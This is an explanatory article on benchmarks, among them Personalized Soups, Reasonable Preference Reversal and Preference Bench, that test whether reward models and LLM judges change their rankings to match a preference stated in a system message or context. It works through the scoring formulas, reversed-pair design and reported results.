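# Benchmarks that test whether reward models follow preferences stated in a system message

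## What it means to rank answers by a stated preference

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and an answer and scores the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to choose among several answers from a language model. Researchers test reward models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests, each with two or more answers, and the researchers decide in advance which answer should score highest.

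Most reward model benchmarks measure whether a model scores good answers above bad ones. Since 2023, several research groups have built benchmarks for a narrower skill. These benchmarks add a sentence or passage stating what the user wants, such as a short answer or one written for an expert, and check whether the model's ranking changes to match. This matters because many questions have no single best answer. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical question, where the better reply may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. The paper also cites agreement rates as low as about 65% between human annotators picking the better of two answers.

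### How reward models learn and what they do

No one has a formula for a good answer, so developers let the reward model learn from comparisons. People (or, often, other language models) look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then takes a language model and, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, attaches a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a single number. Write that number as $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the request and $y$ the answer. Training adjusts the model until the answers that people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

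$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The benchmarks therefore compare scores only between answers to the same request.

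The scores are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N selection is simpler and doesn't change the language model. The language model writes N answers to a request, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. A wrong ranking does more harm in training, because a consistent error changes the language model itself, whereas an error in best-of-N selection affects only one reply.

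A scalar reward model has the extra layer and is trained to output one number per answer. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) that receives the request, the answers and written instructions on how to judge, then writes out a mark or a verdict. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) also counts a third type, the implicit reward model. This is a language model trained directly on preference pairs, and its probabilities for each answer serve as the score.

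A scalar reward model has no separate input for judging instructions, so it receives a user's stated preference only as part of the text before the answer. The preference affects the score only as far as training has made it do so. An LLM judge can receive the same preference as an explicit criterion. Sources disagree on whether judges are better overall. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits generative models of this kind with greater accuracy, whereas Lambert finds that they tend to trail trained reward models on the benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a scalar reward model came first with 84.1% and LLM judges took the next two places with 82.1% and 80.5%, which is close enough to support either view.

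### Where users put their wishes

Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. The system message (or system prompt) comes before the user's request and tells the model how to respond. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that there is now some consensus that its purpose is to hold instructions that apply throughout the conversation and override conflicting instructions elsewhere. One example in the paper sets up an assistant for writing sales emails and requires a tone that is "always neutral and never too excited".

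Companies that build products on a language model write many system messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls these companies operators to distinguish them from end users. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in software code, reports that 64% of them consist of two messages, and 96% of those pair a system message with a user message. This suggests that developers mostly treat the system message as fixed configuration and the user message as the part that varies. The content of system messages is consistent with this. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and found that operational specification took up far more of the text than statements of values or rules about refusing.

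End users can also state preferences in ChatGPT's custom instructions setting. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises people to use it for stable preferences, such as their role and preferred tone and formats, and to keep the chat prompt for the task at hand. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that users on the free plan can store up to 1,500 characters, and directs developers who want a similar effect to the system message.

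In loose usage, a system message is any text that someone places ahead of the request to steer the answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, reserves the word "system" for messages from OpenAI and calls those from application builders "developer" messages. It also explains why models need defaults. Someone who asks for code may want a detailed explanation or only code that runs, and without further guidance the model has to choose one. OpenAI therefore specifies defaults, many of which users and developers can override.

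A reward model used to train such an assistant needs some default ranking for requests that come without a stated preference, and it has to abandon that ranking when a preference points the other way. A scoring function that takes only the request and the answer as input can't do this. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes what happens when one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the developer pools their choices. The two answers end up with about the same score, which serves neither user. Writing the preference into the text removes this conflict because "Formal, please" plus the question and "keep it casual" plus the question are different inputs, so a reward model can rank the answers in opposite orders for the two.

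### The test item and its score

A test item for this skill has four parts: a preference statement $s$, a request $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The statement determines which answer counts as preferred. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of items on which the preferred answer gets the higher score. With the statement supplied, it is the context accuracy:

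$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, r(s_i, x_i, y_i^+) > r(s_i, x_i, y_i^-) \,\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Zhou and Li use this formula with the preference included in the request. Removing $s_i$ from both scores while keeping the labels unchanged gives the no-context accuracy.

The cleanest design uses every pair of answers, $a$ and $b$, twice, once with a statement that favours $a$ and once with an opposite statement that favours $b$. A reward model that ignores the statement $s$ gives each answer the same score both times. Whichever answer it ranks first, it is right on one item and wrong on the other, so it scores exactly 50%, however good its judgement is in other respects. Ties are an exception. The favoured answer must score strictly higher, so a judge that gives both answers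 the same whole-number mark misses both items and can fall below 50%. If a test uses only one of the two statements for each pair, chosen at random, such a model scores 50% on average, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 pairs.

Pitis and colleagues built a test set of reversed pairs, and their no-context results support the argument. Without the stated preference, nine models scored between 49.4% and 52.3%. The same models scored between 80.0% and 95.0% without the criteria on Preference Bench, an older set that comes with written criteria but doesn't reverse its pairs. Supplying the criteria changed no model's score by more than 2.2 points. The better answer in that set mostly looks better even without the criteria, so high accuracy with them is little evidence that a model took them into account.

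### The default gap

Even with reversed pairs, accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose a reward model scores two correct answers to the request "explain inflation", one several paragraphs long and the other two sentences. With no preference stated, it scores the long answer 1.2 points higher. Such a bias toward length is realistic. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1.2-point lead means a 77% probability that the long answer is preferred.

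A system message asking for two sentences might shift the default gap of 1.2 points by 0.8 toward the short answer. The long answer would still lead by 0.4, its probability of winning would drop to 60%, and the item would count as a failure. If the shift were 1.6 points, the short answer would lead by 0.4 and have a 60% probability of winning, and the item would count as a success. Both shifts are in the right direction, but only the second is larger than the default gap and so reverses the ranking.

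The opposite statement, which asks for a full explanation, is easy for this reward model because it already scores the long answer higher when no preference is stated. Across the two items, a shift of 0.8 therefore gives 50% accuracy, the same as no shift, and a shift of 1.6 gives 100%.

This all-or-nothing count is right for best-of-N selection, because the user receives only the top answer. In reinforcement learning, the smaller shift would weaken the push toward long answers for a user who asked for two sentences, but would not remove it. The example also shows that a score depends on the pairs as much as on the reward model. When two answers are nearly equal in generic quality, meaning how good they look when no preference is stated, a slight shift is enough to reverse their ranking. A test set full of such pairs will produce higher accuracies than one in which the wanted answer starts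 well behind, even if the reward model responds equally strongly to the stated preferences in both.

### From accuracy to the share of pairs followed

Since 50% is the floor for a reward model that disregards the statements, raw accuracies sound better than they are. A simple conversion helps. Suppose the reward model follows the statements fully on a share $f$ of the pairs, ranking both versions correctly, and ignores them on the remaining pairs, where it gets one version out of two right. Then

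$$A = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 2A - 1.$$

The share of pairs on which a reward model follows the stated preference is twice its accuracy, minus one. An accuracy of 70% means the model follows the preference on 40% of the pairs, and an accuracy of 85% means it does so on 70%.

This rule of thumb rests on assumptions that real data meet only roughly. Every pair must appear under both opposite statements, the labels must be right, there must be no ties, and the reward model must never get both versions of a pair wrong. If it gets both wrong on a share $g$ of the pairs, the same arithmetic gives $2A - 1 = f - g$, the share of pairs followed minus the share ranked backwards. The rule also understates how far the scores respond, because it counts a pair as ignored when the statement shifts the scores without reversing their order, as in the 0.8-point case above.

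The first assumption matters most. In experiments by Pitis and colleagues, Prometheus-2, an open model built for judging answers against written criteria, reached 95.1% accuracy on Preference Bench. The rule would convert this to 90% of pairs followed, but the model reached 95.0% with the criteria withheld. The rule's results are meaningless for pairs that aren't reversed, and the accuracy without the criteria is the first figure to check.

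### Why the standard benchmarks miss this skill

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its core is 2,985 trios of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. They cover ordinary chat (358); harder chat, with trick questions and subtly altered instructions (456); safety, where the right answer is sometimes a refusal (740); and reasoning, which mostly pairs correct code with buggy code (1,431). The premise is that one answer is better for factual or clearly qualitative reasons, so a good reward model will always pick it.

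The premise is sound for bugs and factual errors, since hardly anyone wants code that fails. But it means that the items have no stated preference $s$. The label is the same for every user, so a reward model that ranks answers the same way for everyone could score 100%. Zhou and Li call this the assumption of a universal preference. Adding a statement afterwards doesn't change accuracy much. When Pitis and colleagues added descriptions of each subset's criteria to RewardBench, the accuracies of their nine models changed by between −2.3 and +3.4 points.

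RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor, is harder and was designed to track how reward models perform in use. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties (questions with several equally good answers). Outside the ties domain, the reward model has to find the one right answer among four, so random guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues excluded subjective preferences and chose items with objectively right answers. They used a system message to create some of the wrong answers in the factuality domain, instructing a language model to insert subtle errors.

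The 160 prompts for precise instruction following come closest to a stated preference. Each has a constraint, such as answering without the letter u or ending every sentence with an emoji, and only one of the four answers obeys it. A reward model that ignored the constraints would have little basis for picking the right answer. The overall leader scores 66.3% on this subset, well above chance, so reward models evidently respond to some explicit demands. However, the subset never reverses a constraint, for example by asking which of the same four answers would suit a reader who can't stand emojis. Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that obeying the constraint hadn't otherwise made the answer worse. That check is sensible in a test of instruction following, but it tends to exclude cases where the wanted answer looks worse by ordinary standards, which are the cases where a stated preference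 has to override the default ranking.

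## Personalized Soups: six one-sentence preferences

A simple form of the reversed-pair design appeared in *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to train language models for users with conflicting tastes. The paper proposed training one model per taste and averaging the parameters of the models a user needs, hence the "soups" in the title. This required preference data for each taste, which other researchers have since reused as a test set.

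The data cover three dimensions, each with two opposed preference statements:

| Dimension | First statement asks for | Second statement asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An answer an elementary school pupil can easily follow | An answer only a PhD student in the field could follow |
| Informativeness | A concise answer that gets to the point | A very informative answer with all the background |
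| Style | A friendly, witty answer, as from a close friend | An unfriendly answer |

Each statement is one sentence that opens with "Generate/Choose a response" because it serves as an instruction both to the language model that writes answers and to the judge that picks between them. Jang and colleagues assume that a user holds one preference from each dimension, which makes eight possible combinations.

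### From prompts to comparisons

Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, an open set of instructions with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. They added a preference statement to the prompt and had Tulu-30B, an open model based on Meta's LLaMA, write two answers. GPT-4 then picked the answer that better fit the statement. It judged by one statement at a time, so tone did not affect judgments of conciseness.

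Both answers in such a pair try to satisfy the same statement, and the difference between them may be slight. Jang and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on these pairs was less robust during reinforcement learning. They therefore added a neutral and a negative answer for each prompt, and trained the reward model on four comparisons:

1. Of the two positive answers, the one GPT-4 picked beats the other.
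2. A positive answer beats the neutral answer.
3. A positive answer beats the negative answer.
4. The neutral answer beats the negative answer.

The second and third comparisons use one of the two positive answers, chosen at random. Tulu-30B presumably wrote the neutral answer with no stated preference and the negative answer for the opposite preference. If so, GPT-4 decided only the first comparison. The other three labels follow from the instructions behind each answer, so they are right only if Tulu-30B followed those instructions.

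The second comparison trains the reward model to score an answer that fits the statement above an ordinary one, even where most people would prefer the ordinary one. Swapping "concise" for "very informative" can reverse the third comparison.

### One reward model for all six statements

Jang and colleagues tried two designs. In one, each preference had its own reward model. In the other, a single scalar reward model read the prompt, then one preference statement, then the answer. (The statement came after the request, so this is a system message only in the loose sense.) For a user with three preferences $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the single model scored the answer three times, and the average became the reward:

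$$R(x, y) = \frac{r(x, s_1, y) + r(x, s_2, y) + r(x, s_3, y)}{3}$$

The single model worked better. Jang and colleagues suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale. If one reward model scored friendly answers six points above unfriendly ones, and another scored concise answers one point above long ones, tone would count for far more than length in the average. A single reward model can also have uneven scales, but at least the same parameters produce all three scores.

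This is early but thin evidence that a scalar reward model can use a preference written in plain text. The finding appears in a footnote without figures, and it concerns the language models trained on the rewards. Jang and colleagues don't report how often the reward model itself ranked answers correctly.

### How far people confirmed the labels

The paper's human evaluation checks GPT-4's labels only indirectly. Jang and colleagues chose 50 open-ended prompts from an existing evaluation set, such as "Explain sarcoidosis to me", and removed any wording that already implied a preference. They had 24 crowdworkers compare answers from models trained with several methods under the eight preference combinations. GPT-4 made the same kind of comparison.

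The crowdworkers therefore judged the finished language models, not the pairs used to train the reward model. The main results also combine the verdicts on all three dimensions to determine the winner, so they don't show how often people and GPT-4 agree about a single preference statement.

GPT-4's verdicts don't match the crowdworkers' well where the two can be compared. When the two leading methods were compared and there was a winner, GPT-4 favoured the merged models 53% of the time and the crowdworkers favoured them 44% of the time. Some of this difference may be chance. The detailed human results contain 30 comparisons per combination, not 50, and only 153 of the 240 between these two methods had a winner, so the standard error of the crowdworkers' figure is about four percentage points. Even so, the human results are weak support for the labels.

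### Later use as a test set

Several research groups have since tested models on these data. Their scores measure different skills despite looking similar. Some models are given the preference statement, some must infer the preference from past choices, and some are trained to follow a single preference.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) took the last approach in *BAPO*. They removed the preference statements from the prompts and fine-tuned a separate copy of Phi-3-mini, a small language model, for each of the six preferences. The answer written for a copy's preference counted as preferred, and those written for the other preferences counted as rejected. Accuracy across the six copies averaged 93.2% with a standard training method and 97.8% with the paper's new method. Because each copy always applies the same preference, these scores mainly show that the six kinds of answer are easy to tell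 apart. Some of the rejected answers also don't conflict with the preference. For example, a friendly answer counts as wrong for the "concise" copy even if it is short.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats the six statements as six users and trains a language model without showing it the statements. The model had to learn each user's preference from 8,239 to 9,356 comparisons. GPT-4 judged the model's answers, so the results are win rates, not ranking accuracies. On average, the model won 70% of the time against Tulu-7B, the model it was trained from, which was given the statement but had not been trained on the comparisons.

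The comparisons with Tulu-7B without a statement also show which preferences go against a model's default behavior. The trained model won all of them for the users who wanted concise or unfriendly answers, but only 60% for the user who wanted very informative ones. This fits the idea of a default gap, since a model that already gives plenty of information gains little from learning that a user wants it.

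*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on the same six simulated users. Again, the models never saw the preference statements and had to learn from each user's choices. On every pair, at least one user disagreed with the others. An ordinary reward model trained on all users' choices together scored 49%, about what the reversed-pair argument predicts for a model with one ranking for all users. Giving each user a separate reward model raised accuracy to 80%. The best method, which learns individual tastes and shared patterns together, reached 86%. Under the earlier conversion, this means it followed the user's preference on roughly 72% of pairs.

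One of the weaker methods in that study puts the user's identifier in front of the prompt, which is a little like stating a preference. It scored 50%. Unlike the word "concise", an identifier carries no information until the model has learned what that user likes, so this score is little evidence of how well the same reward model would have followed the actual statements.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, supplied examples of the user's earlier choices in the prompt, so this is another test of inference. Their own trained model, AlignXpert, reached 81.7% at best, while three ordinary chat models scored between 34.6% and 49.4%. (Accuracy here means favouring the right answer more strongly than a reference model does, so it isn't quite the usual pairwise accuracy.)

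Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest of those scores, but a second experiment suggests that it mostly kept the same ranking whatever the user's history showed, rather than understanding the preferences backwards. Li, Guan and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, both in the history and in the test pair. Qwen's accuracy rose to 64.3%, making the average of its two scores 49.4%, and it successfully reversed its ranking on only 5% of pairs. A version of AlignXpert trained on 7% of the data scored 76.5% before the swap and 79.5% after it, and reversed its ranking on 60% of pairs.

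*PersonaVLM* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a version with 1,800 cases. The overall scores are plain averages of the three dimensions, which implies about 600 cases each. PersonaVLM is the system the paper introduces, and the others are open models included for comparison.

| Model | Expertise | Informativeness | Style | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PersonaVLM | 51.2% | 53.7% | 44.0% | 49.6% |
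| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.7% | 54.6% | 35.2% | 47.1% |
| InternVL3-38B | 52.8% | 53.3% | 32.8% | 46.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 47.2% | 51.8% | 26.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.0% | 49.3% | 23.0% | 37.1% |

Nie and colleagues write that the models work from a "given user profile". That could mean the preference statement or a record of past choices, so these figures may not measure how well the models follow a stated preference. The figures are also hard to interpret. If each case is a choice between two answers, guessing would score 50%, and even the best overall score is just below that. Style scores as low as 23% would need further explanation, such as unbalanced cases or a stricter scoring rule.

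None of these five reuses, then, gives a clear ranking accuracy for a reward model that reads the six statements.

### Weaknesses of the data

The labels are machine-generated and based on how well an answer fits a single preference statement. GPT-4 didn't have to check whether the PhD-level answer was correct, so a model can learn to sound expert without being right. For example, *Personalized Soups* includes a sample answer from the finished model for expert, informative and unfriendly answers, which was asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. The model strings together taxonomic terms and concludes that it is a herbaceous plant "rather than a fruit". A reward model might also pass by using surface features, such as separating the concise answers from the informative ones largely by word count.

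The simulated users are also unrealistically consistent, since each always chooses according to the same one-sentence preference. Dong and colleagues doubt that real people's consistency exceeds 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The fixed wording is a more serious problem for studying stated preferences. The same six sentences guided the writing of the answers, GPT-4's choices and the training of the reward model. A reward model could learn to treat them as six arbitrary labels and still fail on a request in someone's own words, such as "I only have a minute, what's the gist?" Jang and colleagues later added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, but trained new models to cover them, which leaves open whether a reward model trained on the first six sentences could follow a seventh. Later datasets vary the wording much more, by combining several preferences in one system message or collecting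 statements from real users.

One of the six statements asks for an unfriendly answer, which few people want, so developers will rarely encounter this preference. The statement still has some value as a test because an unfriendly answer looks worse by ordinary standards, and a reward model can rank it first only if the statement overrides the model's default. The request for a very informative answer is much easier, since a model biased toward longer answers can get it right without using the statement. An average over the six statements mixes these easy and hard cases.

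Training on such data also made a reward model less accurate on RewardBench. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model separately for each of the six users, and accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on safety and from 96% to 76% on ordinary chat. They didn't test which of the six preferences caused the drops, so the unfriendly one is only a possible cause.

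## Reasonable Preference Reversal: pairs that only the stated criterion can decide

A reward model trained on the six fixed sentences of *Personalized Soups* may treat them as six labels without learning what they mean. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues released Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset that gives each pair of answers its own preference statements. Each item is a reversed pair, with one request, two answers and two contexts. The contexts are short texts about what the user wants, and they favour opposite answers. Both preferences should be ones that a sensible person might have, which makes them closer to ordinary use than a standing request for unfriendly answers.

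### Criteria and scenarios

One RPR item is about pineapple on pizza. One answer might treat the question as a joke, while another might explain how sweet fruit and salty ham work together. Neither is better in general, so a reward model needs information about the person asking to choose between them. RPR supplies this information in two versions. In the criteria version, one sentence names the features the answer should have. The scenarios version describes a situation, and the reader must infer which features would suit it. The sketch below shows the difference with invented wording.

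| Version | Context that favours the joke | Context that favours the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The answer should be playful and make the reader laugh. | The answer should explain how the flavours combine. |
| Scenarios | Someone is writing a speech for a friend who loves pizza. | A cook is deciding what to put on a new menu. |

The scenarios version is harder because the reward model has to infer from "a cook is planning a menu" that the cook wants to know about flavour before it can compare the answers. Real system messages contain both criteria, such as "Keep answers under 100 words", and text that is closer to a scenario, such as "You are helping customers of a hardware shop".

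RPR has 10,167 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. In human checks of 100 samples, agreement with the labels was 97% and 95%. That is high for preference data, where agreement can drop to about 65%. Most of that disagreement presumably comes from people assuming different criteria when none is stated, which RPR avoids by stating the criterion.

With a sample of only 100, though, an observed rate of 95% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 89% and 98%. A few percent of the labels may therefore be wrong, and differences between reward models that score above 95% don't mean much. The check also tests only whether people can see which answer a context favours, not whether users would write such contexts.

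### Two sources of error

RPR follows from Pitis and colleagues' argument that preference data are so inconsistent because annotators often work from incomplete instructions and different annotators want different things. They propose splitting the judgement into two steps, first choosing a context for the request and then comparing the answers given that context. Under their bound, the total error is at most the error a reward model would make if it knew the true context, plus the error from guessing the context wrongly.

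The bound can be written with probabilities. Let $q_c$ be the share of people sending a request who have context $c$ in mind, and let $p_c$ be the probability that the first answer beats the second in that context. Averaged over everyone who sends the request, the first answer wins with probability $p = \sum_c q_c\, p_c$. A reward model has its own versions of these quantities, $\hat q_c$, $\hat p_c$ and $\hat p$. Then

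$$|p - \hat p| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_c q_c\,|p_c - \hat p_c|}_{\text{judging error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_c - \hat q_c|}_{\text{guessing error}}$$

The proof uses an intermediate reward model that has the right shares $q_c$ but keeps the actual model's judgements $\hat p_c$. This intermediate model differs from the truth only in its judgements, so the distance between them is at most the judging error. It differs from the actual model only in its shares, so the distance between those two is at most the guessing error. For example, if the model moves 20% of the people from one context to another, the average can't change by more than 20 percentage points. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the truth to the actual model is at most the sum of the two errors.

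Numbers make the point of the split clearer. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about pineapple want a joke and 40% want an explanation. The joke wins 90% of the time among people who want one and 20% of the time among the rest, so overall it wins 62% of the time. Now take two faulty reward models:

- Model A judges perfectly in each context but thinks that 80% of people want a joke. It puts the overall figure at 76%, which is 14 points too high.
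- Model B has the right shares but judges badly. It gives the joke an 80% chance among people who want one and a 40% chance among people who want an explanation. It puts the overall figure at 64%, only 2 points off.

Model B looks much better than Model A on pooled data with no context, because its errors in the two contexts run in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. But once users state what they want, Model A makes no errors, while Model B is off by 10 points for one group and 20 for the other. A benchmark that reports only how well a reward model predicts the average annotator would wrongly rank Model B higher.

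This is the main reason to test separately whether a reward model follows a stated context. When a system message settles what the user wants, the model has nothing to guess, so only judging error remains. A developer can reduce guessing error by asking users what they want or by collecting data about them, but neither helps if the reward model still misjudges the answers once it has that information. Pitis and colleagues suggest that collecting contexts alongside preferences may be a workable way to serve people with diverse tastes. That plan depends on low judging error, which RPR is designed to measure.

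The bound is only an upper limit, and the total error can be far below it. Model B, for example, has a judging error of 14 points but a total error of 2. The bound also doesn't determine which of the two errors is larger in practice.

### What the models scored

The nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored about 50% without a context and much higher with one. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an LLM judge, and for a reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained. The last two columns show the share of pairs on which each model follows the statement, calculated from its accuracy using the earlier conversion.

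| Model | Criteria accuracy | Scenarios accuracy | Pairs followed, criteria | Pairs followed, scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | about 80% | about 50% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral model (CARM) | 98.5% | 96.2% | about 97% | about 92% |

GPT-4 Turbo's error rate was 9.9% when a sentence named the wanted features and 25.2% when it had to infer them from a scenario. In terms of the bound, a scenario brings back some of the guessing error because it narrows down the context without fully stating it. A judge that wrongly infers that the cook wants a laugh will pick the joke, even if it can easily tell jokes from explanations. A scenario could also cause errors at the comparison stage, for instance if a long description distracts the judge. The two error rates alone can't separate these explanations.

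Given this drop, someone writing a system message for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge would have done better to list the features they wanted than to describe the audience and leave the model to infer them.

The other model in the table is the context-aware reward model (CARM), which Pitis and colleagues built by fine-tuning Mistral, an open language model, on comparisons that come with a context. On the datasets they tested, it judged answers in context better than both GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta. Its error rate rose from 1.5% with criteria to 3.8% with scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo's error rate rose by the same factor, about 2.5, but from a much higher start.

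The CARM result shows that a reward model can learn to use preferences written in thousands of different ways, a question *Personalized Soups* left open. The weak results of other reward models are therefore probably due more to their training data than to a limit of the method. Ordinary preference data seldom contain the same pair with opposite labels, so training on them does little to teach a model to use a stated preference.

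It is less certain how well CARM works on other data, because the RPR test data resemble its training data. The same process produced both, so CARM may have learned patterns specific to the dataset, such as which features the contexts tend to mention and how they phrase them. CARM's score of 98.5% is slightly above the human agreement of 97%. That difference could easily be chance, since humans checked only 100 samples, but a score this high leaves no room for RPR to measure further progress by models trained on it. Pitis and colleagues also scored these models on Multifaceted Bench, which is a fairer test because its data come from elsewhere, and which combines several preferences in one system message.

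All these scores come from models available in 2024. Much stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so its 74.8% on scenarios doesn't indicate how a current judge would score. The test's construction and the order of difficulty it revealed are less dated.

### Why Preference Bench gives a different picture

On Preference Bench, by contrast, withholding the criterion barely changed the scores because of how the benchmark was built. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) made it in *Prometheus 2* to test their judge model of the same name. They started from an existing set in which each request has a criterion and five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5. Pairing the five answers with each other gave ten pairs per request, or 2,000 pairs from 200 requests. In each pair, the answer with the higher existing score became the preferred one.

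All ten pairs for a request therefore use the same criterion, and no item uses the opposite criterion. The paired answers also differ widely in score. Only four of the ten pairs are one point apart, while three are two apart, two are three apart, and one pairs the best answer with the worst. An answer that scores 1 for clarity or empathy is likely to be poor in other ways too, so a model can usually pick the winner by generic quality.

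The scores that Kim and colleagues report fit this explanation. On Preference Bench, PairRM, a small reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 81.8%, compared with 75.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. UltraRM, another ordinary reward model, scored 87.0%, compared with 85.5% for a version of GPT-4. On a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, ties excluded, the same GPT-4 scored 79.9% and UltraRM only 56.0%. If Preference Bench depended on careful reading of criteria, reward models trained on general preferences would be unlikely to match GPT-4 there while falling so far behind on other comparisons.

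Preference Bench can still show whether a judge recognises large and small differences in quality along a named dimension. Kim and colleagues also understood the problem that RPR addresses. They illustrate pairwise judging with two answers that both count as helpful, where the verdict might change with the criterion, but their test set doesn't contain the second criterion that would change it.

### Criteria that ask for nonsense or bad answers

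In RPR, each answer has some merit. Pitis and colleagues also tried criteria that ask for nonsense or for a bad answer. These create the hardest conflict between a stated preference and generic quality, because nearly everything a reward model has learnt about answers favours the wrong one. Such requests are unusual but can be reasonable. A teacher may want a flawed essay for pupils to correct, and Malik and colleagues needed a language model to write subtly wrong answers when they built RewardBench 2.

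What a score on such a test means depends on the labels. For example, a reward model might choose the better answer in 90% of ordinary pairs before researchers add a criterion that asks for the worse one. If they keep the original labels, the model scores 0% if it follows the criterion perfectly and 90% if it ignores it. If they reverse the labels to match the criterion, those scores become 100% and 10%.

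A score of 50% also means something different on RPR, where a model gets it by ignoring the context. With the original labels and a starting accuracy of 90%, a model that follows the criterion on a share $f$ of the pairs, and keeps its default ranking on the rest, scores $0.9 \times (1 - f)$. A score of 50% then corresponds to $f \approx 44\%$, so the model has moved far from its default but still fails to follow the criterion on most of the pairs.

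When the request is for nonsense but both answers are ordinary attempts to help, neither answer is nonsense, and the worse one is only probably closer to it. Even a reward model that follows the request has no certain way to choose between them, so a perfect score may be out of reach.

Pitis and colleagues found that existing models generally benefited from a context but failed to take it fully into account. A later paper, *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), finds much of this shortfall in cases where the stated preference is unpopular. It tested Qwen3 models of several sizes as judges on a similar two-way design, in which some test sets have criteria that favour the answer most people prefer and others have criteria that favour the less popular answer. Given the criteria, the judges handled both kinds of test set, but they were less accurate on the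 unpopular side by a significant margin in every comparison. The paper attributes this gap to popular preferences instilled during training, which pulled the models' verdicts away from the criterion.

Reporting RPR accuracy separately for contexts that agree with the model's default ranking and contexts that oppose it would show directly how often a stated preference overcomes that ranking. Each pair has one context of each kind, so the overall score averages an easy half and a hard half. GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8% on scenarios means that it got at least 49.6% of the hard ones right, since it can't have scored above 100% on the easy ones. By the same reasoning, it got at least 80.2% right on the hard half for criteria.

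*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of a model keeping its default judgment when the criterion changes. The test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with specific criteria written by clinicians. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether an answer met a criterion. Another small model, Mistral-7B, then reversed the criterion's meaning, while the conversation and the answer stayed the same. The verdict should flip each time, but the judge changed it in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by the language model Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by LLaMA.

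A default view of quality can't fully explain these figures, because the judge often fails even when the criterion stays the same. In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. Some of the reversed criteria may also be faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. For example, if a criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and its reversal requires an incorrect dose, an answer that mentions no dose fails both, and the judge is right not to change its verdict.

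Pairwise tests such as RPR avoid that problem, because one answer has to win. They also remove another distortion. Bagaria and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the text of the criterion alone could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance. This may be partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Whatever the cause, a criterion that makes a judge stricter or more lenient with every answer affects both answers in a pair alike, so the effect cancels out when the benchmark compares their scores.

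### A later use of the test set

Researchers have also used RPR without the reversal. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted part of the test set by the kind of feature the context asks for. They kept five categories with more than 80 samples each and measured how well a reward model can adapt to each from five example comparisons.

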